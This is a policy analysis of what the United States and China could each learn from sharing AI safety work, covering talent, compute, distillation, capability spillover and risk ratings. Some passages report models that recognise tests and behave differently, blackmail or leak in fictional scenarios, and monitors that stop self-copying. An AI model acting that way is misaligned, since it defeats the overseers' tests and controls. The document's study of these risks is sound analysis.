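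Stanford also ran workshops with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020, which Brandt and Hecker (2023) describe in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*. The Chinese participants learned American methods for analysing how terrorists might attack. In related discussions on North Korea, both sides had something to teach. Hecker had seen North Korean nuclear sites that his Chinese colleagues had not, and they could compare North Korea's progress with the early years of China's own programme.

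Hecker believes that the civilian work greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, including weapons sites, because the civilian institutes passed on what they had learned. But he writes that the Americans don't know how much the weapons complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it.

There is a similar disagreement about civilian nuclear power. Pan's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* argues that long technical engagement benefited both countries. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* attributes much of the Chinese industry's growth to systematic acquisition of foreign technology. Both can be right, since the United States could gain from safer Chinese reactors while its companies lost ground to Chinese competitors.

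Official cooperation on nuclear security has since stopped again. The centre still operates, and on 28 and 29 July 2026 it hosted an unofficial meeting of Chinese and American experts, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit (NTI (2026)).

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon doesn't make the weapon more powerful, so the United States had little reason to mind how well Soviet engineers learned to make one. Many AI safety methods, however, also make models more capable. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can prevent accidents, but it also makes the model more useful to a company or an army. Because of this capability spillover, the state that learns more may gain power as well as safety.

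Nuclear safety measures can also bring military benefits. A government that trusts the locks on its weapons may spread the weapons over more bases or keep them readier to fire. A warhead's safety features are also hard to separate from the rest of its design. Chinese scientists told Hecker in 1994 that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. A Chinese test during his visit served mainly to prove the principles of a more advanced warhead, according to research by Hui Zhang of Harvard. China did not demonstrate a warhead with explosives that are hard to set off by accident until July 1996. The same series of tests produced lighter, smaller and safer warheads.

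When a safety method changes how an AI model itself works, safety work resembles warhead design more than it resembles permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. When the method stays outside the model, as in protecting a data centre from thieves, the work resembles guarding nuclear material. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the example of permissive action links to argue that the United States may want to make Chinese AI safer without making it more capable. It suggests that avoiding technical subjects may be safer, and that the two countries could discuss risk management and incident reporting instead.

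If Ding is right, that caution would leave engineers who have only exchanged incident reports without the tacit knowledge or trust to share a complex safety method quickly in an emergency. RAND also points out that emergency cooperation may depend on experts having worked together beforehand.

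## Measures of what the United States and China can each absorb in AI

Whether engineers could use a rival's safety method in an emergency also depends on the expertise and computing power available in their own country. Suppose American testers show Chinese colleagues how to test whether a model is deliberately hiding a dangerous ability. To use the method, the Chinese engineers would have to understand why it works, adapt it to their own models and find enough computing power to run it thousands of times. They would gain little from the Americans' help if they could have read about the method in a paper. The United States and China differ on each of these points, and neither is ahead on all of them.

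### Researchers and where they trained

China now employs more of the world's leading AI researchers than the United States does. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang compare AI talent in the two countries in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). China's share of top researchers rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Mainland China and Hong Kong together also accounted for more than half of the papers at a leading AI conference, compared with about 32 percent for the United States, according to The Star's *Basically a Chinese racket* (2026).

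Few of these researchers seem to have come back from America. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had left for Chinese companies or universities. China's growth must therefore come largely from people who never left or who returned straight after their studies. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a Hoover Institution and Stanford University study that found Chinese researchers working on frontier models who had never trained, worked or published abroad.

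The few researchers who return to China can matter a great deal. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* mentions Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before founding Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent.

For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). A Chinese team is therefore more likely to include someone who knows how an American laboratory works than an American team is to include someone who knows how a Chinese one works. This probably gives China the higher relative absorptive capacity, which is the ability to learn from a particular partner. The ratio overstates this advantage, because the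 Chinese researchers who stayed in America can also explain Chinese work to their American colleagues.

### Safety research and joint papers

These figures cover AI research in general, and someone who designs faster chips or better translation software may know little about testing a model for deception. No reliable public count compares how many people work on AI safety in the two countries, so China's lead in AI researchers doesn't show that it could make better use of safety knowledge.

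The joint papers described by Bucknall and colleagues are only a partial substitute. Their count covers safety papers with American authors and shows where the foreign co-authors worked, so it leaves out papers Chinese researchers wrote without Americans. A paper with co-authors in both Britain and China counts once for each country. The count also excludes 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it ends around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. No newer count of joint American and Chinese safety papers appears to be available. China was the most frequent foreign partner, which shows that researchers from the two countries could work together on safety before 2023, but the count may not reflect how often they do so now.

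### Computing power and models

The American lead in computing power is much larger than either country's lead in people. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine to one. The writer Dan Wang gives roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Neither figure can be exact, partly because Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, as Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told a US commission (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026).

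China can't yet make up the difference with its own chips. In testimony to Congress, Feith cited estimates that the Chinese company Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Money is also a constraint. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

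The gap between the two countries' best public models is fairly small. Mahmood cites the research group Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023. Lohn estimates the gap at about half a year, and Wang at six to nine months.

Some reports give percentages that make the gap look smaller. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, cites a Stanford report that put Anthropic's best model 2.7 percent ahead of DeepSeek's early in 2026, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October. These percentages can be consistent with estimates in months. If the leading models improve by 3 percent on some test in seven months, a model that scores 3 percent lower is seven months behind. But all these comparisons leave out models that outsiders can't test, so the gap between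 the strongest models inside the laboratories could be larger.

A seven-month lag is not much of an obstacle to absorbing safety knowledge. Chinese engineers work on models that resemble last year's American ones, so most testing methods should carry over. China also has many companies that could adopt a method. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

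### When knowledge needs computing power

A laboratory can understand a safety method and still lack the computing power to use it. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. A test that takes up 2 percent of the American laboratory's computing power would take up 7 percent of the Chinese laboratory's. Its managers might run a smaller version or skip the test, particularly if they are already late with a new model.

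The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November target for a flagship model with about 3 trillion parameters, and that new American limits on renting chips abroad could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, who might want to influence American policy, but the details fit what Chinese executives have said publicly about chip shortages.

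Research speed grows more slowly than computing power, because researchers must wait for the results of some experiments before they can plan others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same relation held more widely, a laboratory would need four times the computing power to work twice as fast, and the American advantage in absorbing new methods would be smaller than nine to one.

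The opposite argument is that a shortage of chips makes some knowledge more valuable to China. Language models compare each piece of a text with all the others, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. An analyst told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had cut the complexity of these calculations about tenfold because they had fewer chips, while American laboratories at first used more chips. Z.AI says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models about three to four times its size.

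Suppose a joint project finds a way to run the test with half the computing power. The Chinese laboratory saves 3.5 percent of its total computing power and the American laboratory saves 1 percent, so the discovery helps China more. But if the method also halves the computing power needed for training, both countries can do twice as much as before and the ratio between them stays the same. China would catch up only if it applied the method more widely than the United States did, or if the savings let it do something it could not do before, such as train a much larger model on time.

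### What China already learns from American models

Chinese researchers can read American papers, and Chinese companies learn from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A joint project would add to what China already learns in these ways.

The US government made its strongest accusations about distillation in September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly evaded American restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries and shared subscriptions.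 The agencies also alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless. It argued that developers everywhere use distillation, including American companies that have distilled Chinese models (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The article, published in the state-run Global Times, also objects that the advisory contained no evidence.

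The advisory describes methods and lists models, but it doesn't publish records that outsiders could check, and some of its dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and its list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then the period they give is wrong.

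The evidence that Chinese developers use distillation in general is better. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. They published this themselves in November 2024, and their paper doesn't show that anyone broke into an account or acted for the state.

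People disagree most about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that independent innovation would not have kept Chinese models a steady few months behind, but repeatedly distilling and releasing models would. However, the lag could also be steady if Chinese engineers needed a few months to learn from American papers and new recruits.

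Z.AI's delay is more informative because it followed a change in access. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that better American safeguards against distillation had contributed to the new model's delay. Even so, Z.AI released GLM-5.4 the same month. Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies a good deal of time and money, but the public evidence doesn't show that they would be far behind without it.

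Distillation also leaves out much of what safety work needs. It can show how an American model solves a coding problem, but reveals little about how the company checked for deception during training. The answers may be unreliable too, because the American agencies advised companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, and Lohn mentions leaked Anthropic code meant to poison models that try to copy the company's product. A safety tester who sends thousands of automated questions can look much like a distiller. Agreed access to an American model would therefore give Chinese testers the confidence they now lack that they are testing the real model.

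Such access would be valuable because few outsiders have it. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model for testing before release, even though Britain is an American ally.

### What the United States already learns from Chinese models

American researchers can study China's open-weight models more closely than Chinese researchers can study the best American models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, so researchers can see which internal signals appear when the model gives a false answer, change some of its parameters, and repeat a test a million times without the developer noticing. With a closed model, they can usually only ask questions and read the answers.

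According to Lohn, American companies have lost their lead in open models to China. Even major American companies use Chinese models, because running them on their own servers keeps sensitive data in-house. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese models. American companies also publish some open models, including one from OpenAI that the distillation advisory lists among Moonshot's sources, but they keep their frontier models closed.

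The papers released with Chinese models explain many design choices, including ways to save computing power that American laboratories can copy. They seldom explain which experiments failed or how a team knew a training run was going wrong, and the weights don't contain the training data. An American engineer with the files therefore has most of what is needed to test the model, but not enough to build its successor.

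A joint project that gave Americans access to published Chinese models would teach them almost nothing new. Americans don't know how Chinese companies test their models before release, what they hold back or how they respond to accidents. Their ignorance of these subjects resembles NASA's ignorance of the Soviet space programme before Apollo-Soyuz.

### Microsoft Research Asia

Both countries appear to have gained from Microsoft's laboratory in China, Microsoft Research Asia. Neural networks had become harder to train as they gained layers, and the laboratory solved this problem with deep residual networks. These add a shortcut that carries a layer's input past it, so the layer has to learn only a correction to that input. Microsoft paid for the work and could use it first, researchers everywhere could read the paper, and Chinese engineers learned to do frontier research without leaving China.

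The later careers of the paper's four authors make the private benefits look less even. Kaiming He moved to Facebook's research laboratory in California. Jian Sun and Xiangyu Zhang joined the Chinese company Megvii, and Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, a Chinese self-driving car company. In 2019 the US government placed Megvii on a trade blacklist, accusing it of involvement in the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Kai-Fu Lee, the first head of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

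China therefore probably gained more trained people, while the United States mainly gained a share in a common benefit. It is less clear how much of China's gain depended on Microsoft. Without Microsoft, some of these engineers might have trained at American universities and might then have stayed, as most Chinese doctoral graduates there did. The United States could have had more of them, but it might have waited longer for residual networks.

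Both countries gained from the laboratory, but they might not both accept the same bargain now. Bucknall and colleagues point out that safeguards that seem sufficient may prove inadequate once governments regard a technology as sensitive, and give AI in the early 2000s as an example. Microsoft could also profit from its Chinese staff's work for as long as they stayed, whereas a government that ran a joint safety laboratory would get no comparable return from researchers who went on to work for its rival.

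### AI research agents

Cohen and Levinthal assumed that people did the learning. AI research agents, which can read papers, write code and run experiments with little supervision, may now do some of it. A laboratory without a specialist in some testing method could have its agents rebuild the method from a written description and try it on the laboratory's models. The staff would still need to judge the results, but they could begin with less prior knowledge.

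If AI agents do more of the research, absorptive capacity depends more on chips and less on where researchers trained. Computing power determines how many agents a laboratory can run and how many experiments those agents can carry out, so the American advantage should grow. Chinese laboratories could use agents too, and models seven months behind may be good enough for much of this work. Nobody has measured how much agents help one country learn from another.

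Agents could also weaken the protection that tacit knowledge provides. Lohn's example is the machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips. A thief who stole the designs would still lack the decades of experience that engineers need to keep such a machine running. But companies that want agents to help with this work have to write that experience down in a form that agents can read, and spies can then copy it.

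In a joint safety test, testers who work through AI agents leave a record of their instructions, their corrections and the results they found suspicious. A rival with the full record could give it to its own agents the next day, whereas General Motors needed about two decades to apply Toyota's methods consistently. The rival's agents would still miss anything the testers noticed but did not type.

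### Who would probably learn more

How much a country can absorb depends mainly on whether it already has access to the knowledge and whether it has the chips to use it.

| Kind of knowledge | Who would probably learn more | How firm this is |
|---|---|---|
| Published tests and lists of hazards | Neither, since both can already read them | Fairly firm |
| Weaknesses of closed American models | China, which has little reliable access now | Fairly firm |
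| Weaknesses of Chinese open-weight models | Neither, since both can already test them | Fairly firm |
| Methods that need a lot of computing power | The United States | Fairly firm while the chip gap lasts |
| Methods that save computing power | China, though both would benefit | Uncertain |
| Tacit skill in testing models | China, because more of its researchers know American laboratories | Weak |
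| How the other side's companies test and respond to accidents | The United States | Weak |

The firmer judgements rest on differences in access and computing power that are large enough to hold even if the figures contain some errors. The weaker judgements depend on what people could learn from each other in person, and there is no good count of safety researchers in either country to test them against.

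China would have the most to gain from a project that opened American frontier models to joint testing, since Chinese companies already release the weights of many of their own. But the leading Chinese companies could quickly stop releasing them. American researchers would then lose their best way to study Chinese models, and China could offer access to those models in return for access to American ones.

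## Technical assessments of which AI safety work passes on capability

Governments worry most about unequal learning when it involves capability spillover, which is knowledge from safety work that also makes a rival's AI more powerful. Researchers have measured how closely safety scores correlate with general ability, and experts have judged the risks of sharing each kind of safety work.

### How a safety method became a product

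The best-known example of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a request for a recipe with more requests for recipes, because many web pages contain series of similar requests. Developers who use RLHF ask people to choose the better of two answers. They train a second model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits goals that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as being helpful without doing harm.

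OpenAI used RLHF to turn its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) presents this as progress on alignment, which means getting a model to act as its users intend. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85 percent of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. A smaller model is much cheaper to run, so *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a researcher's note written soon afterwards, recommended the work even to people who cared only about capability.

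The small model was better than the large one at applying what it knew to the user's request, though it didn't know more. RAND notes that developers can use RLHF to train a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology.

People in the field disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI as a whole. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method from 2017 to 2020, still defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), but he didn't think that all progress on RLHF was progress on alignment. In the online discussion of his post, one participant estimated that ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. According to another comment, training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. A later comment put the $10 billion at 2 to 5 percent of all AI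 investment, enough to bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks.

These are rough guesses about total progress, and they don't show which country gained more. If a simpler baseline method would have worked almost as well, little of the gain is due to the more complex one.

### Whether safety tests measure general ability

A safety score can rise simply because a model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one score for general ability, then compared how 26 chat models ranked on that score and on various safety tests. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The 12 ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

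| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people or AI judges prefer (two tests) | 0.62 and 0.79 |
| Avoiding bias (three tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards (three tests) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
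| Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (three tests) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

Scores on about half of the tests correlated strongly with general ability. A developer could raise those scores by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The strongly negative correlations for the weapons and cyberattack tests are unsurprising, because a model scores higher on those tests if it knows less.

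Later studies have mostly found that more capable models don't reliably behave more safely. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. It measured ability using rankings from LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had used an earlier version of this ranking to test alignment. Both uses make sense because voters reward skill and helpfulness together, which is also why RLHF has so much spillover.

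Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more general knowledge completed more tasks in a simulated shop (a correlation of 0.60), but they were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (−0.44 with safe behavior) and hardly better at resisting jailbreaks (0.08). Adding newer models, for a total of about 40, changed the last two correlations to −0.16 and 0.34. These differences could be due to chance, so neither relationship is well established.

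Newer models show a similar pattern in *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual lives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for capability, but 0.09 points lower for avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol, from the American company OpenAI, scored 1.06 points higher for capability than Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but barely higher for avoiding harm.

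More capable models are better at recognising what is safe or right, but they don't necessarily act on it. Ren and colleagues found that general ability correlated with knowing moral norms, but also with flattering users. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were better at spotting unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents' actions, but their own behaviour was no safer overall.

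If a safety property improves as models become more capable, a rival will get it anyway, and a joint project adds little. If it doesn't, the rival needs a method for producing it, and sharing that method could prevent accidents.

These correlations show whether more capable models are safer, but not whether a particular safety method makes a model more capable. To measure that spillover, researchers would have to apply the method to one model and test both its safety and its general capability before and after. Sheehan (2026) compares the two effects in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writing that the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt a method that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The percentages are only an illustration, and nobody has a common unit for safety and capability, but the ratio is still a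 better guide than the label "safety research".

### Four risks of working together

Without such measurements for the work that rivals might share, governments have to rely on expert judgement. Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks:

- The work could advance frontier AI for everyone. A state that wanted to be the only one with a new ability would lose that advantage even if both sides gained equally.
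- It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose secrets from other fields. For example, experts can't assess how AI might attack a country's networks without knowing a lot about those networks.
- It could give a partner an opening for sabotage, such as hiding a secret way into shared software.

They rate these risks for four areas of work.

| Area | Advances the frontier for all | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
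|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The ratings are the judgements of 22 authors, none of whom lists a Chinese institution. They rest on technical arguments and examples, and nobody has tested them on a joint project between rivals. They often assume that the partners will avoid the most sensitive topics. Verification, for instance, is rated low for helping a rival partly because partners can agree to check only properties that both already know about. The table is therefore more accurate for well-chosen projects in each area than for typical ones.

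### Verification and protocols

A verification mechanism is a technical way to check a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a training run used. States working together on verification would exchange designs for software, devices or inspection procedures. Bucknall and colleagues see little capability spillover because confirming a claim reveals less than investigating a system. If China says it trained a model on a certain dataset, a verification mechanism only has to confirm or refute this. An inspector who had to find out what data the developers used would learn much more.

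A skilled partner could still learn about hardware. Engineers may need to know how a chip works to design a device that monitors it, and inspectors in a data centre may notice how its security systems work. Devices that work with any chip would reveal less. A partner could also hide a flaw in the design and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

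*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends exploring hardware attestation, in which a chip produces proof of facts about itself, and audits that protect private data. If these methods work, they would limit what inspectors see and so ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections reveal too much.

Protocols are written rules and best practices that set out, for example, what counts as an AI incident or how much risk should stop a release. The partners would mainly exchange documents and explanations. Bucknall and colleagues rate all four risks as minimal because a protocol usually records what both sides already know. They worry more about politics, since states and companies sometimes promote standards that favour their own interests.

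The two sides may not know the same things, though. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not yet adopted it systematically. If American experts explained how their companies had set a limit and what they did when a model exceeded it, Chinese managers could avoid some expensive mistakes. This knowledge would be unlikely to make a model more powerful.

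### Infrastructure

AI safety infrastructure is the tools and computers that researchers use. It includes Inspect, the British government's software for testing models, and could include a computing centre shared by several countries. A partner could reuse the tools to develop more capable models, but Bucknall and colleagues think this would usually add little, because so much AI software already exists. They worry more about leaked secrets and sabotage, since shared systems may build on national ones and a partner could use computers meant for safety research to train something else.

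They also argue that sharing infrastructure would make it easier to notice when a rival was using it to get ahead. This is plausible for a jointly run computing centre, because each country could see what the other's researchers were doing there. It doesn't apply to software, which a partner can copy and use at home. A shared centre would probably help China more, because its laboratories have a worse shortage of chips.

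### Evaluation, from question sets to elicitation

Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. What a partner could learn depends on which part of a test the two sides share. Suppose American testers give a model 100 hacking exercises, and it completes 12. When they have it write a plan for each exercise, let it run code and read the error messages, and allow ten attempts, it completes 45. The second result matters more for safety, because a real attacker would also use every available method.

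If the Americans share only the exercises, Chinese testers learn which hazards the Americans worry about and roughly how difficult their tests are, but little about how to build a better model. But the instructions and software that raised the score from 12 to 45 could help a Chinese model the same day, and could also help it repair software or plan a cyberattack. Testers call the use of such methods elicitation, because it brings out abilities a model already has.

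Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which researchers found greatly improved its answers on many tasks. The instruction helps test what a model can do at its best, and developers have also built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. It is only a few words long, so anyone who sees it can use it.

The scoring software carries a different risk because developers can use it to make a model better at the exercises. They can have the model attempt an exercise thousands of times and use the scores as rewards in training. RAND warns that developers could use a test of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks this way. A set of automatically scored exercises is therefore much more sensitive than a list of questions about, say, political bias.

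The two sides need to share some information about elicitation, because a score means little to a partner who doesn't know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, says that reports should document the elicitation procedure. The side that ran the test might say how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use, without handing over the exact instructions. This would make the result easier to interpret, but the other side couldn't fully check it.

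Sharing test questions also carries a risk because good questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks may contain expert knowledge that a government wants to keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of sealed computing environments that can keep test data private, so that a model's owner could have it tested without seeing the questions. Testers who work together could still learn each other's elicitation methods.

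Some evaluation research is less obviously useful for building models. Some models can now recognise a test and behave differently when they do. The Singapore agenda reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research concluded, for this reason, that its tests of Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. A method for making tests look like ordinary use could help both countries and would probably do little to make a model more powerful. But knowing how testers disguised a joint test could also help a developer cheat on it.

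Much of the basic method for evaluating AI risks is already public. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations have moved closer to American and British ones and use some of the same methods. The laboratory might therefore gain little from a joint project on standard tests, while a Chinese company that had never tested for dangerous capabilities could gain more.

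Experts disagree about how suitable evaluation is for joint work. Bucknall and colleagues consider it harder to work on jointly than verification or protocols. Sheehan considers tests for dangerous new capabilities among the most valuable things the two countries could share, but warns that learning how to test for an ability can be close to learning how to build it. The Singapore Consensus lists risk evaluations among the areas where competitors can work together with minimal downside, and cites Bucknall and colleagues' paper in support. The two documents aren't independent, since Bucknall and others contributed to both.

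They may be referring to different kinds of evaluation. A shared test for biased answers and a joint attempt to get the most out of a model's hacking skills both count as evaluation. The second has become more sensitive since the ratings appeared in April 2025. According to the Singapore agenda, new AI models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent, so a method that draws out those skills is now more useful to a rival.

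### Interpretability

Bucknall and colleagues don't rate interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Safety researchers use it mainly to find out why a model behaves as it does, ideally before the model causes harm. The partners would exchange methods, software and findings about particular models.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), from Anthropic, describes one such discovery. An induction head is a small part of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Doctor Lindqvist" and the word "Doctor" appears again, the induction head makes "Lindqvist" more likely to come next. The paper presents indirect evidence that this mechanism might explain most of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

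An interpretability finding can help a safety researcher predict what a model will do, and it may also help an engineer design a new kind of model that keeps the same ability with less computing power. RAND reports that interpretability has inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. These designs were no safer, but they made AI more accessible to developers with few chips, including Chinese developers under American export controls. RAND doesn't show how much computing power the designs saved. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey that compares model designs, discusses induction heads at length, so people who study model design take an interest in interpretability findings.

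*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers have adapted several interpretability methods, with varying success, to models that don't use the standard transformer design. A difference in design between two states' models therefore only partly limits what one can learn from the other's interpretability work.

The spillover from interpretability research is harder to predict than the spillover from evaluation. An elicitation method is useful immediately, but a discovery about a model's internal workings may lead nowhere or inspire a better design years later. On Bucknall and colleagues' scale, most interpretability projects would probably carry a minimal to moderate risk of advancing capabilities. Researchers could keep other secrets out of the work by studying open-weight models, but they would then learn less about the closed American models, whose most sensitive part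 is their inner workings.

### Training-based alignment

Training a model to behave well probably has more spillover than any of the four areas in the table. The partners would exchange training data, software and knowledge of which methods had failed, and a skilled partner could use much of this to train a model for any purpose. As with RLHF, a method that makes a model follow safety rules more reliably may also make it follow military orders more reliably.

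Narrower training may have less spillover. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of studies on AI agents, found that training aimed at safe behaviour had reduced vulnerability by much more than would be expected from an increase in general capability. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. Both findings suggest that developers can make a model safer without first making it much more capable. They don't show that the training left capability unchanged, or that a partner couldn't reuse the method for other purposes.

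Some safety methods deliberately make a model less capable. Developers can remove texts about making weapons from the training data, or train a finished model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. The Singapore agenda recommends research on both for open-weight models and describes filtering the data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. If Chinese companies adopted a better filter, their models, including any copies that criminals downloaded, would become less useful for making weapons. But a complete list of the texts to remove would also show someone who wanted to build a weapon what to read, so the partners might share the filtering software and keep such a list secret.

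Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that the two countries exchange best practices for alignment and control. Control means keeping a model within a safe environment and limiting the damage it can do. A monitor that stops a model from copying itself to another computer works from outside the model, so its details would reveal less about how to build a more capable model. Bucknall and colleagues similarly think that jointly testing monitoring systems is less risky than jointly testing models. But a good monitor can make a rival more willing to use powerful models, even if it doesn't improve them.

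### Whether low disclosure means low benefit

Bucknall and colleagues rate only the risks of each area and say that they did not investigate the benefits. A government can therefore use their table to see which projects are less dangerous, but not which are worth doing. They rate protocols as the least risky area to share, but that rating does not reflect whether anyone would follow the protocols.

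RAND's more cautious advice from January 2025 raises the same question. It recommends staying with subjects such as risk management, incident reporting, lessons from running a safety institute, and "red lines", the points at which a model's abilities or behaviour should cause more concern. RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same technical secrets eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

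Cooperation that discloses little can still improve safety, because missing technical knowledge is often not the main obstacle. According to the Singapore agenda, developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and they need stronger incentives to use them. Rules and incident reports could help create those incentives while revealing little about how to build a model. The rescue satellites that the United States and the Soviet Union ran together saved hundreds of people with almost no exchange of technology.

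How much such talks could achieve depends on the problem. In the table below, the middle column draws on the Singapore agenda, and the last column is a judgement based on it.

| Problem | What is mainly missing | How much rules and incident reports could help |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images of child abuse | Common standards and wider use of existing tools | A lot |
| Hacking with the help of AI | Better tests, faster repairs and shared reports of attacks | Partly |
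| Models that behave differently during tests | Tests that still work when a model recognises them | Little |

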